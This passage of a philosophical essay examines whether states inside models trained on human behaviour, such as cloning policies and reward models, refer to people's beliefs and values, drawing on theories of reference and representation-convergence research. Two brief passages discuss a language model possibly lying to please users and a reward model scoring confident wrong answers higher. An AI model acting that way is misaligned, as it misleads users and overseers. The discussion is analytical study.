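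Taken alone, this shows that values are hard to infer, but they could still exist. Steiner also claims that the brain holds no stored utility function, so anyone extracting one must make choices, such as how to handle a person saying different things at different times. This is a convincing argument against a complete and exact ranking of everything, but it is less convincing about the man without a seatbelt, because any sensible model of him will include that he would rather not die.

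### Predicting values that nobody has shown

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is much more optimistic about how orderly values are. By a value he means a psychological fact about how a person would judge an outcome if she encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. He says that he knows nothing about Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that this person values not having a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from the fact that a scorpion threatens health, which the cousin surely values, and not from the cousin's behaviour around scorpions.

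His starting point is a Bayesian model of how people understand one another. An observer has prior probabilities for a person's values and beliefs, and updates them on what the person does:

P(values, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | values, beliefs) × P(values, beliefs).

If Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies will conclude that he made a mistake.

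De Font-Reaulx argues that the same reasoning applies between one value and another. A person values some outcomes in themselves and others because of what they lead to. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much she values o in itself, and the sum runs over every other outcome x that o affects. In its simple form, the impact can be rearranged as

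Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

The impact of an option o on an outcome x is how much a person cares about x, multiplied by how much she thinks o changes its chances. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. The impact is −10 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 2. If the injection itself is worth −0.5 to her, because her arm will hurt, being vaccinated is worth 1.5 overall. If she believed she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth −0.5.

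An ordinary utility function would contain only the 1.5. De Font-Reaulx objects that this leaves out the reason for the number, and that treating the 1.5 as Miriam's reward leads to the conclusion that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. An observer who correctly identifies the reason can predict how she would feel about a nasal spray, or about a catastrophe that has never happened.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people can predict one another in this way. Quillien and colleagues (2023) had participants watch a partner make two trade-offs and then predict the partner's other decisions. Across studies with 200 people in total, the participants' predictions matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. But these decisions depended on how much the partner valued someone else's welfare, which is far simpler to estimate than a person's values as a whole.

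The theory explains how values follow from other values, which leaves the most basic ones unexplained. The prediction about the scorpion works because nearly everybody wants to stay healthy, so it depends on something like Lewis's principles of humanity. De Font-Reaulx mentions that people also value fast cars, free speech and the survival of the tiger. If somebody values tigers for their own sake, an observer can't infer this from her other values. The formula also doesn't remove the trade-off between belief and desire that left two readings of Karla open. If Miriam minded flu twice as much but expected half the benefit from the vaccination, the impact would be the same, so the observer has to use prior probabilities to decide between the two readings. And since V is a single number for each outcome, the model can't represent preferential gaps.

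### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The pointers problem would be less serious if humans and machines tended to divide up the world the same way. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, think they largely do. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things the words could mean. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and researchers can successfully merge parts of separately trained networks.

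Wentworth and Lorell also prove when such agreement is guaranteed. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Once we know the bias, we can't learn anything more about one batch from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this property of the bias mediation. Which side the coin favours has a different property, redundancy, because we can almost certainly infer it from either batch alone unless the coin is nearly fair. They prove that any variable with mediation determines any variable with redundancy. This is because anything we can infer from either batch alone is information the batches share, and a variable with mediation accounts for all the information they share. So if another learner makes the same predictions about the flips using a different hidden variable, and this variable fully accounts for the connection between the batches, it must also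 determine which side the coin favours. It needn't determine the exact bias, because we can't infer that exactly from either batch.

A natural latent is a variable with both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is their standard example, since any large enough part of the gas reveals it. Natural latents don't always exist. Tom's happiness isn't one if the observations are single photographs, because you can't tell from a smile whether he is happy. A month of his conversation and a month of his sleeping and eating might each show whether he is miserable, though probably not precisely how happy he is. If so, the theorem supports agreement about whether he is miserable, but not about his exact degree of happiness.

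The theorem also requires both learners to make the same predictions about the same observations. Ana's concept of happiness helps her predict Tom. A model trained only on Ana's choices predicts Ana, and may never receive information about Tom's sleep or conversation.

The best-known evidence for convergence concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *Representing Beauty* (2025) applies the idea of convergence to beauty, and cites work that translated between different models' representations without matched examples. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovers a structure shared across people directly from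 their neural data.

Some of this convergence comes from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common measures give unrelated networks a positive score, and that the score rises with the width of the networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. For two networks of 24 layers, that means 576 comparisons, any of which could score highly by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairing of inputs to measure the scores that chance alone would produce. Most of the convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how close those items were.

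*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights resembled one another more than trained ones did, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a standard measure. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Among trained models, it found similarity mainly in how they process their inputs, and most strongly on problems where their reasoning failed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't represent the same thing unless something determines what they are about.

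Shared structure may still be useful. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* gives evidence that a system whose representations resemble a person's can learn her values more safely. But a system could agree with her about which pictures or sentences are similar and still disagree about what matters.

### Which values are definite enough?

Steiner's scepticism suggests a workable test. A representation can refer definitely to a person's value if every acceptable way of modelling her attributes the same value to her. If acceptable models attribute different values, and no other fact about her decides between them, the reference is vague at best.

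Not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom and not wanting to die are clearly definite values. People's preferences, feelings and considered judgments are consistent about them, and they follow from basic values that almost everybody has. Ana's taste for tea is probably definite too, if she enjoys tea and would stand by the preference, though its exact strength may not be. It is also a definite fact about Ana that she wants Tom to be happy. What she wants for him is definite when he is plainly happy or plainly miserable, but vague in between if happiness is only a useful summary.

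The woman who served the ghosts definitely cared about them, and a model could represent that she did. But it could not refer to the ghosts, because they don't exist, and there may be no fact about what she would value in their place. Similarly, someone torn between political freedom and material security may have no ranking of the two until she makes one. If she has none, no fact about her would make a model's exact figure for how much freedom she would trade for security right or wrong.

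## What would make an internal state refer to a mental state and not to behaviour?

Suppose Ana has a definite belief about where the tea is. A model that predicts her behaviour may still contain nothing that is about this belief. Philosophers have several theories of what makes one thing about another, developed mostly to explain how brain states can stand for things outside the brain. These theories have different implications for cloning policies.

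We can try them all on one case. Ana keeps her tea in one of two cupboards, left or right, and every few weeks somebody moves it to the other. She usually knows where it is, but sometimes she finds out a day late. For now, assume that she always wants tea. A log records which cupboard she opens each morning, and a cloning policy uses recent entries to give the probability that she will go left tomorrow. The policy contains a number, h. When h is high, the policy gives left a high probability. On most of those days, Ana believes that the tea is on the left, but the tea is also there, she went left that morning, and the latest log entry is "left". So h could refer to any of these things, or to nothing.

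### Information and causes

Fred Dretske built a theory of representation on the way one thing carries information about another, as smoke does about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives his 1981 condition that a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. The state represents the information it carried at the end of a learning period, so it can still be wrong later.

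But Ana is sometimes absent-minded, and was during training, so a high h didn't guarantee that she held a particular belief, only that the log contained one of the patterns that switch h on. Read strictly, the theory therefore implies that h represents a pattern in the log. If we instead treated absent-mindedness as a breach of the background conditions, a high h would make her movement as certain as her belief, and we would have no reason to prefer either as what h represents.

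Other philosophers require only that a state raise the probability of what it represents. Suppose Ana's movements match her belief 90% of the time, the log matches her movements 98% of the time, and h matches the latest log entry 99% of the time. If these errors are independent and left is as common as right, h carries the following amounts of information, where 1 bit would be enough to tell left from right with certainty.

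| Link in the chain | How often h matches it | Information in h about it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | 99% | 0.92 bits |
| Movement | 97% | 0.81 bits |
| Belief | 88% | 0.46 bits |

h carries the least information about Ana's belief, and with different numbers the belief could at best tie with her movement. If the belief affects h only through her movement, h can't carry more information about the belief than about the movement, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality.

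Jerry Fodor looked for a causal law instead. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* quotes an early version, on which a symbol expresses a property if, by the laws of nature, all and only instances of the property cause the symbol to occur. This is too strict, because a horse mistaken for a cow in the dark can also cause a thought about cows. Fodor later proposed that a thought refers to the cause on which its other causes depend. Horses cause thoughts about cows only because cows do, whereas cows would still cause them if nobody ever mistook a horse for a cow.

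This test favours movement over belief as the referent of h. If Ana's movements stopped affecting h, her beliefs would stop affecting it too. But if she came to move purely out of habit, her movements would still switch h on. So the link from belief to h depends on the link from movement to h, but not vice versa. The same reasoning favours the log entry over the movement, since a forged entry would also switch h on.

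Theories of reference based on causes or information face a problem of distance along the causal chain. Belief causes movement and movement causes data, so such a theory needs some reason to pick the belief as the referent rather than another link in the chain. The same problem arises for people. A dog affects somebody's brain only through the light reaching her eyes, yet she sees and thinks about the dog, not the light. A theory that always chose the nearest link would be wrong about people, so it isn't very reliable about h either.

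### Functions that come from training

A purely informational theory also has trouble explaining error. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains how an appeal to history can help. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex for detecting edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it is wrong because it has failed to perform its function. Theories of this kind are called teleological, and they usually take a state's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the explanation of error as an advantage of these theories, but notes the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects what it is thinking about now.

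In a cloning policy, training takes the place of evolution, though it repeatedly adjusts the weights of one network instead of selecting among many networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this difference may not matter, because according to some prominent theories, including Nicholas Shea's, learning is enough to give a state a function.

We can ask what function training gave h, just as we can ask what function evolution gave a state in a frog's brain. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. According to Karen Neander, the brain state that triggers the snap represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to such things. According to Ruth Millikan, it represents food, because the systems that use the state help the frog only if there is food in front of it. Neander's approach suggests that h represents a pattern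 in the log, not Ana's belief, because the earlier layers of the network learned to respond to that pattern. Millikan's suggests that h represents Ana's next movement, again not her belief, because the later layers succeed if she does go left.

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to teleological theories. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that nobody has yet answered it convincingly, then offers its own answer. Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as those we normally attribute to thoughts.

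Shea's theory gives more support to the view that h refers to Ana's belief. On this theory, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the thing helps explain how the system performs its task. The policy's task is to predict tomorrow's movement from last week's log. It can do this because something about Ana stays the same from day to day. If that is her belief, the belief is part of the explanation. But if she goes left out of habit, the explanation is the habit. So on Shea's theory, what h refers to depends partly on why Ana behaves as she does.

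Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's immediate function, predicting the next word, from its ultimate functions, which can concern the world. They argue that a model can acquire an ultimate function when people rate its answers for truthfulness, because its success then depends on the facts. The cloning policy receives no comparable feedback. If h is wrong about what Ana believes but the policy still predicts her movement, training does not correct the error.

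Recording more of Ana's life wouldn't change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Scientists fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it would still be learning to continue recordings. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that being linked to this sensory data would by itself make the network's states refer to anything outside the recordings.

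In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the board because this helps it to predict. But Ana's log doesn't determine what she believes in the way that the list of moves determines what is on the board. Wojciech Kryszak objects in a comment that engineers also select the internal states of an ordinary feedback controller because those states guide successful behaviour. His objection shows how undemanding the theory is but doesn't refute it, since Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system with such states understands anything.

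### One cause of many actions

So far h has depended on one kind of action. Suppose instead that the log records five: which cupboard Ana opens, where she puts a new packet of tea, which way she points when a guest asks for tea, where she sets down the teapot, and which cupboard she checks before going shopping. Each action matches her belief 90% of the time, independently of the others. There are no recording errors, and h is high when at least three of the five actions favour left.

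Now h matches her belief, previously its worst match, 99% of the time, but matches each single action only 90% of the time. This is because absent-mindedness affects different actions on different days, so the errors tend to cancel out, while the belief affects all five actions every day. This is how a state can refer to something further back in a causal chain than the nearest link. If many different effects have one hidden cause, and the state combines those effects in a way that follows the cause, the cause is a better candidate for the state's referent than any of the effects.

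The same example helps distinguish Ana's belief from the tea's actual location. When somebody has moved the tea without her knowing, her actions and h both still indicate the old cupboard. The example also helps distinguish her belief from her desire. Which cupboard she opens depends on whether she wants tea, but where she directs a guest does not, or at least depends on a different desire.

h could still refer to behaviour, because it perfectly matches the pattern in which at least three of the five actions favour left. By the data-processing inequality, h can't carry more information about Ana's belief than about all five actions together. We therefore need a reason besides the correlation to say that h refers to her belief rather than to that pattern.

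Dretske considered such a case in 1986, in which an animal can detect a poison by its look or its smell. The animal's internal state might represent the poison or "this look or that smell". Dretske replied that if the animal can learn new signs of the poison, then over the animal's lifetime the state corresponds only to the poison and not to any fixed list of looks and smells.

This reply works less well for a policy that has finished training. Its weights no longer change, so a fixed, though perhaps enormous, list of log patterns activates h. But the list may have changed many times during training. If h first depended on which cupboard Ana opened, and later also on the teapot and the guest, her belief explains why h came to depend on all of these signs better than any list of them does.

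A disposition to act as if the tea were on the left might explain the same actions as well as the belief does. If belief is just a disposition of this kind, properly interpreted, as some interpretationists hold, the two explanations don't compete. But if belief is an inner state that causes the disposition, a record of behaviour is unlikely to show whether h refers to the belief or the disposition, because the disposition is closer to the data and unifies the same actions.

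The reply from many effects also requires a varied record of behaviour. A tally of lefts and rights contains only one kind of action, so a state in the policy has little opportunity to track a belief more closely than a movement. A chess record is better because a player who thinks her king is in danger will show it in many different moves. Raters' choices between two answers are all one kind of action, but they cover many subjects, so a value such as honesty could still affect them in many separate ways.

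### Defining a state by its role

Theories based on use, or inferential role, start from how a system uses a state instead of what causes the state. On such a theory, the word "and" means what it does because of the inferences people draw with it. Suppose Ana no longer always wants tea, and the policy contains a second number, k, that is high when she prefers tea to coffee. When h and k are both high, the policy predicts left. When h is high and k is low, it predicts right, where the coffee now is. In the policy's calculations, h plays the role that folk psychology gives to the belief that the tea is on the left, and k plays the role of the desire for tea. A use theory would count that as a reason to say that h represents the belief.

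Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many systems of representations could be equally coherent. Something has to connect one of them to the world, and the roles representations play inside the system can't do this alone.

Scientists have introduced terms for things they couldn't observe by saying what those things do. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's motion that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Even before anyone had seen this planet, "Neptune" could refer to whatever planet was pulling on Uranus. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's motion, but there was no such planet, so "Vulcan" referred to nothing.

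Frank Ramsey described a general version of this method in 1929. Take a theory, replace each term for something unobserved with a variable, and say that there are things that fit. For Ana, a very small theory might become:

There are states B and D such that hearing that the tea is on the left causes B, thirst causes D, and B and D together cause her to go left.

David Lewis used the method to define theoretical terms in 1970 and applied it to mental states in 1972. If exactly one pair of states in Ana plays these roles, or comes close enough, "belief" and "desire" refer to that pair. By analogy, h and k might refer to whatever in Ana has the same pattern of causes and effects.

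The analogy shows that a state could refer to something nobody has observed, but not that h does. Le Verrier meant to name a planet, and he already knew what planets were. Training produced h because it made the log more predictable, not because anyone meant to name a cause.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic difficulty in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all we know about some part of the world is that it contains four things, and that some relation connects the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth. A teaspoon, a shoe, the moon and Ana have this structure, because we can list the pairs (teaspoon, shoe), (shoe, moon) and (moon, Ana), and that list counts as a relation. Any four things can be paired this way, so all we have learned about that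 part of the world is that it contains four things.

If a set has enough members, we can find relations on it with any structure we like. To prove this, we pair the members of the set with the members of something that has the structure, and then copy the relations across.

In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued that Ramsey's method doesn't avoid this problem, even though it keeps the words for what we can observe. If the variables can stand for any properties and relations, a theory rewritten in this way is true as long as its observable predictions are true and there are enough unobserved things. For example, the claim that Ana has some property on the mornings when she goes left and lacks it on the others must be true, because going left is itself such a property. If h referred to her mind only through this kind of structure, being right about her mind would require only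 being right about her behaviour.

Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman when they discuss evidence that a language model's representations of colour words have nearly the same geometry as the colours. They conclude that this isn't enough for the representations to refer to colours, because such mappings are trivial to find. For the same reason, the convergence between separately trained networks isn't enough either. Sharing a structure is also symmetric, so if it were enough for reference, Ana's brain would represent the policy as much as the policy represents her.

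One reply to Newman is that not every list of pairs counts as a real relation. Lewis gave this reply, relying on his preference for natural properties. Hilary Putnam objected that this only adds a sentence containing the word "natural" to the theory, and that we could reinterpret this sentence like the rest. Lewis answered that an interpretation that assigns unnatural properties is wrong whether or not the theory mentions naturalness. If Lewis is right, h doesn't refer to an arbitrary collection of mornings. But going left is at least as natural a property as believing that the tea is on the left, so naturalness doesn't help us decide whether h refers to Ana's movement or her belief.

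The other reply is that reference requires causal contact. Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter, and explained that he hadn't really meant that we know only structure. He had always assumed that our perceptions are connected to the physical world in space and time. Requiring a causal connection explains why h doesn't refer to the moon, since no causal chain leads from the moon to h. But it doesn't settle whether h refers to belief or movement either, because h is in contact with every link in the causal chain that leads to it.

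These replies are much stronger when combined with the evidence about roles. Causal contact narrows the candidates to the tea, Ana's belief, her actions and the log entries, and we can then choose among them by role. Only the belief affects all five kinds of action, persists from one day to the next, and leads her to different cupboards depending on what she wants. If h has matching connections inside the policy, there is a good case that h refers to her belief, and Newman's objection doesn't defeat that case. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise allow that structure can contribute to reference if causes and history supplement it.

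### Referring without knowing

Underdetermination makes it hard to know what Ana believes, but it doesn't show that a representation can't refer to her belief, because people refer successfully to things they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who has just learned of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano fits Gödel instead.

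Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that a name refers through its history. Somebody gives a thing a name, perhaps by pointing at it, and others pick up the name from one another, usually without knowing how the chain began. Luke's word refers to Peano because it comes from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Putnam made a similar argument with Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have described their liquids the same way, but each group was referring to its own. A speaker can also rely on experts. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because he used it for whatever the experts call elms.

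Ana could have a twin of this kind. The twin always wants coffee, and somebody in her house moves it, but her log happens to be identical to Ana's. If we train one policy on each log from the same starting weights, with the same random choices, we get two identical networks. If reference works as Putnam says, h might still refer to a belief about tea in Ana's network and a belief about coffee in the twin's. No probe or intervention could reveal the difference, since the networks are identical, so a researcher would have to know where the data came from.

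These arguments show that ignorance doesn't prevent reference, but they don't show that h refers to a belief. Someone who points at a river and says "water" could be naming the liquid, the river, or its wetness. Philosophers call this the qua problem, and they usually solve it by appealing to what the speaker has in mind. A speaker who means to name a liquid can succeed without knowing its chemistry. The history of h contains both Ana's beliefs and her movements, but nobody used h with either in mind.

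Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, describes a similar difficulty in teaching an AI by example. The explanation that best fits the examples people give is "the things the humans would give as examples", which isn't always what they intended, because people make mistakes. If they give examples of strawberries, that category would include a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool them.

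Steiner considered treating the examples as a message. If people choose examples to point something out, the AI should look for what they are pointing at. But the AI would then have to identify those people as the ones doing the pointing, rather than the whole process that produced the data, and Steiner realised that this is itself a problem of reference. The idea helps even less with a cloning policy because Ana, unlike a rater instructed to choose the more honest answer, isn't pointing anything out when she opens a cupboard.

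### Reference through text

Words for mental states have histories too. When people write "Ana wants tea", they use "wants" as their community does, and that use goes back to people who want things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that words from a language model may refer through such histories. They answer the usual objection, that the model receives only strings of symbols, by arguing that the strings' histories connect them to things whether or not the model has access to those histories. Ants might by chance leave a trail in the sand that looks like a sentence about Peano, but the trail would not refer to him because it would have no such history.

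Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a language model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They consider two reasons to deny that it does. The first is that members may need to draw roughly the right inferences from a word, but connections between words are what a language model learns best. The second is that members may need to intend to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such intentions, and warn against requiring more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without having thought about reference. They also admit that learning from many communities at once might make it less definite what a model's words refer to.

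To support their view, they imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would say that he can refer to Peano. But Izzy presumably has beliefs and intentions, so his case doesn't show that something without them could refer.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) complain that Mandelkern and Linzen often switch between asking whether words refer and whether the speaker refers. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the name on the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference, because it depends on the original author's reference. Even a program that copies single words at random from a text produces words that refer. Strings of these words are almost always gibberish, though,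 and they aren't real sentences even when they look like them.

If a language model writes "Ana wants tea", the word "wants" could refer to wanting, as it would on a photocopy, even if no state inside the model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model's internal states can refer too. They point out that most people have never come near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others. They argue that a language model is one more link in this chain of learning, and that the chain, together with training that rewards true answers, can make the model's internal states refer. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

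For mental states, text has an advantage over a record of movements. Somebody who writes "I thought the tea was on the left" is reporting her belief, while a log of her movements contains only the belief's effects. People can be wrong about their own minds, but they are usually trying to describe them. A model that learned from such reports might therefore have a state that refers to belief, even without ever receiving a record of Ana. Only mixed models can acquire reference this way, since a network trained only on chess moves has learned no words for mental states.

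Reference can also shift over time. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. A reward model may start with a state that refers to honesty because of the text its underlying language model learned from. If training on comparisons then adjusts that state until it matches what raters take to be honest, its origin may no longer determine what it refers to.

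A word and an internal state may well get their reference in different ways. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) defends pluralism, the view that many mechanisms can give things their meaning. If that is right, Kripke's theory could be correct for the word "wants" in a model's answer, while a theory based on functions or roles is correct for the internal state h.

### Harding's three conditions

Researchers need a way to test whether an internal state represents a property without waiting for philosophers to agree on a theory of representation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions based on what most theories have in common. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the state to misrepresent the property. Harding regards these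 conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition.

Harding tests for information with a probe. If Z is the property, the information that h carries about it is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. A probe's average error, measured in the same units, can't be smaller than H(Z | h). A probe with a low error therefore guarantees that h carries at least a certain amount of information. For Ana, such a probe could succeed for her belief and for her movement.

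To test whether the system uses information about the property, a researcher removes that information and checks whether the system performs worse. Since nobody knows how the later layers read the activity, Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain. The change should also leave everything else as it was, which is difficult in Ana's case because her belief and her movements are so closely correlated. Removing information about one will usually remove information about the other. If the policy's predictions then get worse, the researcher won't know which loss was responsible.

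The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's examples, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model has a state that represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation needn't mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about a model's own beliefs, calls the condition redundant for its purposes.

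It isn't redundant for deciding whether h represents Ana's belief or her movement, because h is wrong in different cases depending on which it represents. Suppose she believes the tea is on the left but absent-mindedly goes right. h is high, and the policy predicts left. h is wrong if it represents her next movement but right if it represents her belief, in which case the prediction failed because Ana didn't act on her belief. On another morning, she believes the tea is on the right but absent-mindedly goes left. If h is high, the policy predicts her movement correctly, and h is right if it represents her movement but wrong if it represents her belief.

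Harding's account suggests, but does not establish, that h refers to the movement in both cases. On this account, a representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks, which usually, but not always, makes the system worse at its task. The policy's task is to predict movements, so its performance suffers on the first morning but not on the second. However, Harding lets the researcher specify the task, and sets aside whether anything independent of human interpretation could ground what a state means. A researcher who specified the task as finding out where Ana thinks the tea is would reach the opposite conclusion on both mornings, even though the network and the value of h were the same.

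## Does it help to interpret the model itself charitably?

Harding lets the researcher specify the policy's task. We could instead interpret the policy as a whole, as Davidson's interpreter does with a speaker, and let the most sensible overall interpretation determine what each state is about. We would then be interpreting the network charitably, rather than Ana.

### From algorithm to attitudes

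Chalmers calls one version of this "computational interpretation". The interpreter starts from the algorithm a system is running, the states it is in and relevant facts about its surroundings, and works out what the system believes and wants. For a neural network, the starting facts include its weights, current activity, inputs, outputs and history. Davidson's interpreter starts instead from what a subject does, and Lewis's from all the physical facts about a subject he calls Karl. Lewis didn't regard interpreting Karl as a real-life task, because nobody could know enough about Karl's brain. Engineers, however, can read every number in a network and run it again under other conditions.

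The result would be a thought log, a running list of the system's attitudes. Chalmers's sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Each entry must specify an attitude as well as a content, because a network's representation of Australians as unsuccessful could be a belief, a goal, or a supposition.

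Chalmers identifies goals using the principle that, roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. He thinks this principle is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are, so it should hold even for an AI whose psychology is otherwise unlike ours.

Existing methods are far from producing such a log. Probes apply to states resembling beliefs, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. Even the beliefs can be fragile. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a model will also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter who saw only the travel advice would log a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that research of this kind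 needs behavioural evidence too. Chalmers can agree, since his starting facts include a system's outputs.

### What interpretationists say about language models

Most of this debate concerns language models, which at least act by producing text. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether those acts are enough for an interpretationist to attribute beliefs and desires. One objection is that text seems a poor medium for complex action. They reply that somebody who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite Mei and colleagues (2024), who had models play games about dividing money. One version of ChatGPT offered its partner more if it had previously played the recipient. This looks like taking another player's position into account, though the model could also have learned the pattern from text about people.

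Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see a single goal behind it. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. They conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether language models have beliefs and desires.

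Explaining a model's inconsistent answers as lies is risky, because if any inconsistency can count as a lie, no set of answers could show that the model lacks beliefs. The lying hypothesis is useful only if it predicts which answers will change, for example that they will shift towards whatever the user seems to want.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes a view closer to the first reply. He argues that people are talking to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He defines its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires exactly as interpretationists define beliefs and desires, but doesn't claim that they are genuine.

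Lederman and Mahowald look for evidence in how language models coin names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give true facts about them while the user tried to guess who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The facts fit Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have got its reference from earlier uses, as a photocopied name does.

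An interpretationist can say that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald accept such an explanation if it is enough simpler than its rivals and makes accurate enough predictions in a wide enough range of circumstances. By this standard, a falling apple doesn't want to reach the ground, because gravity is at least as simple an explanation and predicts more accurately. Somebody who buys coffee wants coffee, because an explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complex and not much more accurate.

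Other philosophers explain how the name refers without attributing intentions to the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the intentions behind ChatGPT's design. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat with people, and it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. They also think the user's intentions aren't essential, because the name would still refer if a random process happened to produce the same prompt. They find an appeal to the reader more promising, but that account has to explain why a sentence written in sand by the wind is meaningless even though people can read it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* instead denies that there is any reference to explain, because a language model can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions.

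The coined names are modest evidence at best. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can coin such names reliably and leave the testing to others. If they are right, GPT-4 had an intention about Robespierre, but that doesn't show that it represented anyone's mental state. The guessing game does involve another person's knowledge, but a model could play it just by leaving out the real name.

### What could a reward model be judging?

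There is much less to interpret charitably in a reward model, because its only output is a score. If Chalmers is right that wanting something involves acting to bring it about, a reward model on its own has no desires. On his account, a thermostat has a goal as well as a representation of the temperature. A reward model is like the thermostat's thermometer alone. But a thermometer can be right or wrong, so the reward model's scores might still be judgments.

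Suppose raters compare a confident but wrong answer to a medical question with a hesitant but correct one. The raters want correct answers but can't check these two, and 73% of them choose the confident one. The reward model learns to score it 1 higher than the other. This could be a judgment that raters will probably choose the confident answer, which is true, or that the confident answer is better or has more of what the raters value, which are both false.

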